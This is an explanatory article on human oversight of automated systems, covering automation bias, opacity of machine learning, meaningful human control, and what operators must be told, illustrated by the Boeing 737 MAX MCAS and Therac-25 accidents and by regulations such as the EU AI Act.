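# Human judgement in automated systems: what operators need to know, and what engineers cannot explain

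## What do "human in the loop" and "black box" mean?

Human oversight of automation means having a person watch what a machine does and correct it when it goes wrong. For example, a route planner suggests a way to the office, and the driver follows it, ignores it, or notices that it leads into a street that closed last week. Hospitals, banks, airlines and welfare offices use similar arrangements for decisions with far more at stake. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

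The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system while it runs. Designers specify, build or train it. The deployer, such as a hospital or an airline, puts it to use and sets the rules for its operators. The driver is both operator and deployer, and has probably never met the designers.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer signs off every application that a scoring program has ranked. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like a controller who can halt a driverless train. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without anyone approving its decisions or watching over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*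 (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists one more term, human in command, for people who determine how the system functions at a high level.

Decades earlier, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had set out a finer scale, with ten levels of automation for how much of a job the computer does. It appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles whose sensors and mechanical arms a person works from a distance. Sheridan and two other colleagues restated the scale in 2000, in the wording now usually used. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person,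 at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

Level 5 has a human in the loop, and level 6 has a human on the loop. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same share of the work and the levels differ only in what the person is told about it, so information was part of the measure of automation from early on.

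The loop terms specify when a person acts, but not how much the person can change. Chiodo and colleagues sort arrangements by this influence, using a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is the human. They count the "real" queries, meaning pauses at which different human answers can lead to different final outputs, and they exclude emergency stops.

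Their own example is a route planner. If the driver enters a destination, gets one route and can only take it or leave it, the number of real queries is zero, and the authors call this trivial monitoring. If the planner offers the fastest route, the most economical one and one that passes petrol stations, the driver's choice is the single real query and settles the output. That is endpoint action. In involved interaction the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, and it may end by suggesting the train. Here the number of real queries has no limit fixed in advance. (In the mathematics these are a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.)

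The take-it-or-leave-it driver fits the definition above of a human in the loop, because nothing happens until the driver turns the wheel, but Chiodo and colleagues class this arrangement with the human on the loop. The label matters less than the fact that an approval step can be compulsory and still give the approver only the power to stop the process. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because a person who takes part at many points has more chances to spot a fault before the final output. But the more a process depends on human answers along the way, the harder it is to predict and to explain afterwards.

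### Errors of the operator

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. A later section explains why trained people do this. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues divided the resulting errors into two kinds. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes their definition in full.

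An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor cancels a safe prescription because the software raised a false alarm. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alarm appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found both. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. The comparison is needed because people also miss errors without software, and only the additional misses can be attributed to the automation.

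Distrust can also lead to a *false override*, which means overruling the system when it was right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a doctor acts on an alarm about a real drug interaction and dismisses one about a harmless combination.

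Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell a system's good advice from its bad advice. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will have an excellent record, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this as mere compliance because the person has not made that distinction. An operator who rejects every output will catch every error, and so can look just as good on a test that counts only caught errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore requires measuring whether operators leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

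How often people follow a machine therefore reveals little about how well they judge it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with arithmetic, restated here in whole numbers. Suppose a system answers 30 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 right, and an operator follows it on 20 questions and overrules it on 10. If those 10 are the system's mistakes, the final score is 30 out of 30. If the operator instead overrules 10 correct answers and accepts all 10 mistakes, the score is 10 out of 30, worse than the system's own 20. The operator follows the system two thirds of the time in both cases, but the score depends on how well they recognize which answers are wrong.

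### Three kinds of black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see without understanding how it turns one into the other. Whether a system is a black box depends on the person. An autopilot may be a black box to a passenger, less of one to the pilot, and not one at all to the engineer who wrote its control rules. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three reasons why a system can be opaque to someone, and they call for different remedies.

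The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. A lender keeps its credit formula secret because competitors would copy it or applicants would learn to game it. The people who wrote the formula know how it works, so disclosing the formula to the public, or only to an auditor bound to confidentiality, removes this kind of opacity.

A system can also be a black box to people who lack the training to understand it. Reading code is a specialist skill, and a benefits officer given the full source code of an eligibility system would learn very little from it. Courses can help, and so can a colleague who reads the code and explains the rules in plain words. Here too, somebody has the knowledge, and the task is to pass it on.

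Burrell's remaining kind of opacity comes from the way machine learning works. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, so designers do not write rules for refusing a loan. The result need not resemble any chain of reasoning that a person would follow (a later section explains why). The designers can inspect every number and still be unable to say why the system refused a particular applicant. Publishing the numbers or teaching people computer science would not help, because nobody knows the reason for the refusal.

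A single product can be opaque in all these ways. The maker of a commercial AI model may keep its internal numbers private, most customers could make nothing of them, and the maker's own engineers cannot follow them from input to output either. Openness and education would strip away the first two obstacles and leave the last where it was. Plenty of automated systems never reach that point, though. EDPS points out that automated decision-making can run on predefined rules with no AI in it, and where operators of a system like that do not understand it, the usual reason is that nobody took the trouble to explain it. (A big enough tangle of rules may defeat its own authors too, but that is a matter of degree.)

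Even for a learned model, designers can measure how often it fails and on what kinds of cases, and pass that on. These measurements describe what the system does but don't explain how it does it.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. People first asked for a human in or on the loop. As *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts, that did not seem enough, because a person supervising a system far faster than any human may have no real effect on it. The control had to be "meaningful", and diplomats could agree on that word partly because nobody had defined it.

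In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define such control and argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing important. Office workers can be in a similar position. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers had the authority to override the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the form of the outputs made their accuracy hard to assess. Some local managers forbade overrides.

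Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt two conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of responsibility and apply them to machines. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

The condition they call *tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testing for it means considering how the system would behave in different circumstances. For example, a program might correctly sort every photograph it is given into wolves and huskies, but only because the wolves in its pictures happen to stand in snow. It would then label a husky in snow as a wolf. The program fails the condition despite its perfect record, because it responds to the background while the people using it care about the animal. *Realising Meaningful Human Control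 Over Automated Driving Systems* describes control in this sense as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with the reasons and intentions of the people in charge. It does not depend on how directly a person steers.

*Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it. That same person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case, even though everyone means well and the two groups together have all the necessary knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that operators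 have a duty to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check impossible or unduly difficult.

Under this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, so control does not guarantee decent conduct. The account also does not require an operator to be present at the moment of action, provided that someone earlier in the chain understood enough. This conflicts with the position of critics of autonomous weapons who want a human decision before each attack. The definition is not settled either. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing in 17 of the records it examined and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

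Still, a black box makes tracking harder to establish than tracing. Tracing requires an understanding of what a system can do and what may follow from its use, and good testing can give designers much of that even when they cannot follow the model's inner workings. Tracking requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the right reasons, and testing may not show whether it is. The wolf program would have passed any test that used similar photographs. To know to distrust it, someone would have needed to see that it relied on snow, which its score did not show.

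An operator usually depends on other people for this knowledge. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sarah Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, access to the information needed to understand and evaluate the system's decisions, the authority to override them, and intentions that fit the role. A deployer can grant the authority and hire and train conscientious people, but the information has to come from the designers, who may keep it secret, explain it badly or not have it. If designers do not or cannot explain how the system works, what can the person in the loop contribute?

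## What must an operator be told about how a system works?

An operator judges a system's output by comparing it with what they expected. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle in front, but many such systems react poorly to stationary vehicles. A driver who knows this brakes early when a traffic jam comes into view. A driver who is unaware of it expects the car to slow down by itself, and may realise that something is wrong only when it is too late to stop. Both drivers are able and allowed to brake, but they have different mental models, or working pictures of what the system does, why, and what it will do next.

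This picture can leave out a great deal. The driver needs to know what the radar misses, but not how it works. Under a rival view, operators need no picture of the system as long as they have a procedure for every symptom, such as braking if the car fails to slow down. Procedures are easier to teach than engineering and quicker to carry out than reasoning, but they help only if the operator recognises the symptom in time. Boeing relied on this view when it designed the 737 MAX, and the aircraft's two crashes are a well-documented test of it.

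### The designer's model and the user's model

In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), now better known as *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described how people form a mental model of a product. The designer has one model of how the product works, and the user forms another. Designers and users usually don't meet, so the user must build a model from what Norman calls the *system image*, which consists of the product's appearance and behaviour, its controls and displays, and its labels and manuals. If the system image is misleading, the user's model will be wrong even if the designer understood the product perfectly.

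Norman gives the example of his refrigerator, which had one thermostat and one cooling unit, but two controls that looked like separate thermostats for the freezer and fresh-food compartments. One control adjusted the thermostat, and the other set how much of the cold air went to each compartment. Adjusting the freezer therefore changed the temperature of the fresh food too. The temperature took a day to settle after each change, so it was hard to discover the real arrangement by experiment.

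In a 1990 article, *The 'Problem' with Automation*, Norman applied this thinking to aircraft. He imagines one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. In both aircraft, a fault slowly develops that pulls the aircraft to one side. The first officer corrects for it, and would probably mention having to turn the wheel further and further. The autopilot makes the same correction without alerting the captain, until it can correct no more and the captain suddenly has to take over an aircraft that is nearly out of control. Norman concluded that the problem was poor feedback, not the amount of automation.

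### Situation awareness and mode confusion

An operator also needs to know what is happening at this moment, which a good general picture of the system does not provide. The engineer Mica Endsley called this *situation awareness* and in 1995 divided it into three levels: perception (noticing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding what they mean together) and projection (anticipating what will happen next). For example, when the dashboard symbol for "vehicle ahead" disappears in a bend, a driver with situation awareness notices that it has gone, understands that the radar has lost the car in front, and anticipates that the cruise control is about to accelerate.

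A better display can help with perception, but comprehension and projection also depend on the operator's mental model. A driver who does not know that the system speeds up when it loses its target can watch the dashboard and still be surprised. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised Endsley's concept in 2004, arguing that "loss of situation awareness" often just renames an accident after the fact, because an investigator who knows the outcome can always find something the operator failed to notice. This is a fair objection to citing lost awareness as a cause, but designers can still use the three levels to check what a display leaves out.

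Operators have particular trouble when the same control does different things depending on the system's *mode*. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods examined the problem in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). On simple devices, the mode changes only when the user changes it. Cockpit automation can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, so pilots must track changes they did not make.

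In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew could set the autopilot to descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen rate, using the same knob and display window for both. In one explanation that investigators considered likely, the crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in the other mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a descent several times as steep.

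Experience does not remove the problem. In an earlier simulator study, Sarter and Woods built a flight around situations that pilots had said surprised them. Airline pilots could operate the automation in standard situations, but the unusual ones exposed gaps in their understanding that could matter in an emergency.

Taken together, this research suggests six things that designers have to convey to an operator. For adaptive cruise control, they might look like this:

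- **Purpose:** it keeps a gap to moving traffic on open roads, and does not replace the driver.
- **Limits:** it may miss stationary vehicles, and heavy rain can blind it.
- **Current state:** it is on, and it has or has not detected a vehicle ahead.
- **Next action:** it will accelerate to the set speed when the vehicle ahead turns off.
- **Signs of failure:** the "vehicle ahead" symbol flickers or vanishes while a car is plainly there.
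- **How to take over:** the brake pedal switches it off, and the driver needs a certain distance to stop.

Designers can put the system's purpose and limits into manuals and training, because these rarely change during a journey. The display has to show the system's current state and next action. Operators need practice as well as information to recognise a failure and take over.

Operators also need updated information when the product changes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that drivers may learn about a new driver-assistance function from written notes that come with a software update, with no exam or certificate to show that they understood it.

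### Boeing's and Airbus's design philosophies

Pilots get far more training than drivers, and some of what they learn about automation takes the form of general rules. Kahn and colleagues compare the rules of the two leading airliner makers. Airbus sets "hard" limits. Its computers block any command that would take the aircraft outside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Boeing sets "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits and leave the envelope. According to a summary from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing's principles include that the pilot has final authority, that automation should aid pilots and not replace them, and that design should build on pilots' past training and experience.

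Kahn and colleagues do not consider either philosophy better. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and each approach has its own risks. Airbus pilots may lose skills that the computer rarely lets them use, a concern that came up after the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 (covered in a later section).

A consistent design philosophy is useful because it gives operators a simple mental model of the system. A Boeing pilot who meets an unfamiliar function can assume that a firm pull on the controls will override it. An exception that nobody mentions is worse than having no rule, because the pilot will confidently expect the wrong thing.

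### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had such an exception. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes it in detail. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is openly critical of Boeing and the FAA but draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737 airliner with larger, more efficient engines. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At such angles, engine thrust could tip the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken, where FAA rules require it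 to change smoothly.

Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots, and no display showed that it was happening.

Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched between them from flight to flight. If the sensor in use wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick, whereas on the MAX they had to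 follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

#### More power, and no mention in the manual

Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, the program's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

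Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing told the agency that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Forkner knew.

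Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA had required such training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft under their contract, or between $200 million and nearly $400 million in all. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could lead to "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer.

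Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave Congress a different reason. He said that the manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, and that Boeing did not want to add more than was useful. This is generally a sound principle, since a manual that explains everything is hard to use, but here it led Boeing to leave out a function that could repeatedly move a flight control against the pilot's efforts.

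Boeing had also considered a warning light. Notes from a 2014 meeting list an MCAS failure as minor if it was announced in the cockpit and major if it was not, followed by the question, "after all, what would the crew do?" Boeing dropped the separate light and used the existing Speed Trim failure light instead. The proposed light would only have shown that MCAS had failed to activate, and in the crashes MCAS did activate, but pilots would have learned from the light's presence that MCAS existed. Endsley, who testified to the committee, recommended a display that showed when MCAS was on, each time it engaged, and what it was doing to the stabilizer.

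The manual described an alert that would warn pilots if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, including Lion Air's. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell its customers until after the first crash.

#### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

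The next day another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. A sensor had failed after take-off and MCAS had activated four times. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

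On the flight from Denpasar, a standard procedure worked for pilots who had never heard of MCAS, which is the best evidence for Boeing's view that the procedure was enough. But the person who thought of using it was not flying the aircraft. The Lion Air investigators noted that crews who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. Many other warnings added to the confusion. The 737 was Boeing's only airliner line without a system that helps pilots decide which alert to deal with first, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

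Boeing's safety case depended on how fast pilots would react. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Kahn and colleagues quote, later found that pilots' responses on both accident flights and the flight from Denpasar did not match Boeing's assumptions.

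#### How knowledge failed to travel

Several people at Boeing had identified the dangers years earlier. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. When an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, the answer was no, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position, as happened in both crashes.

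None of this reached Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, who approved the redesign. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. As in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapons example, the person who needed the knowledge lacked it, although others in the group had it.

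The FAA knew even less. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, where some employees were supposed to act on the agency's behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any passed it on. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across groups that were not in contact, making it hard for anyone to see what the system could do.

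Boeing denies concealment. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, its lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. The FAA's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. The committee could not say whether Boeing had deceived pilots deliberately or had shown poor judgement, but either way the pilots lacked the information.

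The Ethiopian crash suggests that information about MCAS might not have been enough to save them. Boeing had sent airlines a description of the system on 10 November 2018, four months before that crash. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches but then could not move the stabilizer by hand. Knowing what a system is and how to turn it off is of limited use if the operator has too little time, or if the aircraft is already too hard to control when they turn it off.

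Better information would not have fixed the design either. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that manufacturers should not build in flaws and expect pilots to compensate for them. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use two sensors and agreed to give pilots more information in their manuals.

### The Therac-25

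The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows how a display can mislead an operator who is watching it closely. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, writes in a Military Times opinion piece that three of these were fatal.

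The Therac-25 treated patients with X-rays or electrons, and its operator sat at a terminal outside the treatment room. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes error messages consisting of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. After a less serious fault, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that stoppages were common and that most had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

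On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until the screen read "beam ready". When she started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine defined this as "dose input 2", which did not help her. The display showed a dose of 6 units out of 202, so she pressed "P" to proceed.

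The patient had in fact received an overdose. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when his prescription was for 180. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator restarted the beam. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

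A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that "dose input 2" meant the dose was either too high or too low. If the display had shown this in plain words, the operator would at least have had a reason to doubt the low reading. The display also gave no warning when the radiation exceeded what the machine's sensors could measure.

AECL sent engineers, who tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The centre put the machine back into use, and on 11 April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with her until they could produce Malfunction 54. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised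 operator does. If the software had already registered the data as complete, it used the corrected mode to position one part of the machine but kept other settings from the old mode. It did not check whether they matched.

AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault either until Hager told him to type faster. Norman's account describes information passing from the designer to the user, but here the operator and the physicist knew something about the machine that its designers did not. AECL had also kept hospitals from learning from one another. Hager said AECL told him after the first accident that it knew of no overexposures. But one had occurred in Hamilton, Ontario, months before, and AECL had modified machines in response.

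### Does showing operators more help them?

These accidents show what can happen when operators lack information, but not how much a better display would have helped. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested one in a driving simulator for *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007). They gave some drivers a display that continuously showed the gap to the car in front, how fast it was closing and the time left before a collision. When the cruise control could not brake hard enough, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently than those without it, and they had no collisions.

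Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people drive a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw an indicator of the car's estimated ability to keep driving. Those drivers trusted the car less than the other group did and took over faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. This suggests that a good display can show people when they need to pay attention, so they do not have to watch all the time.

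Other studies deal with systems that recommend a plan. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's three levels into a scheme for displays. The first level shows what the system proposes, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the scheme on people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because it lacked information that the participants had. The more the display showed, the better participants were at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and neither their workload nor their decision time increased.

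In a review first published in 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues examined 17 such experiments. They found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

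More information can also do harm. In a convoy-routing experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues at the same Army laboratory, participants were less likely to accept bad suggestions when they could see the software's reasons. When the researchers also showed the age of the underlying information, which was harder to interpret, some of this benefit disappeared.

The evidence therefore favours showing operators more, within limits, but it comes from short sessions in which failures were frequent. A system that is wrong three times in eight keeps people alert. Most pilots, however, would never have encountered an MCAS fault, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether someone would notice and understand a new display after years in which it never mattered. The experiments also rely on designers knowing why the system acts as it does and being able to display those reasons. This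 may not be true of learned models, which later sections discuss.

### What the rules demand

Some rules now make parts of this list legal or official duties. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, covers the system's current state and how to take over. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It addresses the system's limits through training, which must teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

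The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in a 2026 policy paper that newer military AI needs more than this. Engineers can trace why an older, rule-based weapon system acted as it did. A learned model can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data, and its operator may see only a confident answer. ARI wants Congress to require a standard document for each system, covering the tests performed, representative training data, known ways of failing and appropriate uses, before the military signs a contract. It also proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Boeing's test pilot needed twice that long to work out what MCAS was doing, although diagnosing a fault is a different task from approving a target.

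The EU's AI Act is the most specific about what operators must be told. It applies these duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and divides them between the deployer and the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops the system.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. If the system has technical means of explaining its output, the instructions must describe them, but the article does not require an account of the model's inner workings.

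Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of, but awareness of a bias does not remove it, as later sections explain.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, so designers can learn from what operators find. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

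## Why do trained people accept a machine's wrong answer?

Operators who have learned that a system makes mistakes still accept many of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge a model's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions for each one. The group that saw unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while the group that saw suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but the lower score shows that it did not fully protect them from the model's errors.

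Psychologists have several explanations for this, and more than one can apply to the same person.

### Attention goes elsewhere

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they regard people as slow and unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at this. Earlier research had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks down.

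Taking over is also difficult, because the operator has to step in when something unusual has happened. This calls for more skill than routine work, but skills fade without use. Operators get the least practice on systems that rarely fail, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training. If designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information in less time, the operator can hardly check each decision and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

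In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

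Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998. When a false engine-fire message appeared, every pilot shut the engine down, although the other indicators were normal. About two thirds of them later remembered another sign of fire that had never been there.

In 2000 the same research group found that two people working together made as many of these errors as people working alone. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. This difference makes sense if attention is the problem, because an operator can doubt a wrong instruction but has no reason to look when an alarm fails to sound.

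Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments like these in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and argued that attention is central to most of the findings. People missed many failures of an automated system while doing other tasks, particularly if the system's reliability had been constant. People who only had to watch the system did much better. An operator with other work therefore shifts attention to that work, and every uneventful hour seems to justify the choice. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. They also described people who had looked at the correct information and still accepted the wrong output.

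Eye-tracking has since shown a similar shift of attention in radiologists. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press article from AuntMinnie, describes a study in which an AI failed to flag some cancers. Radiologists looked at these cases less, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

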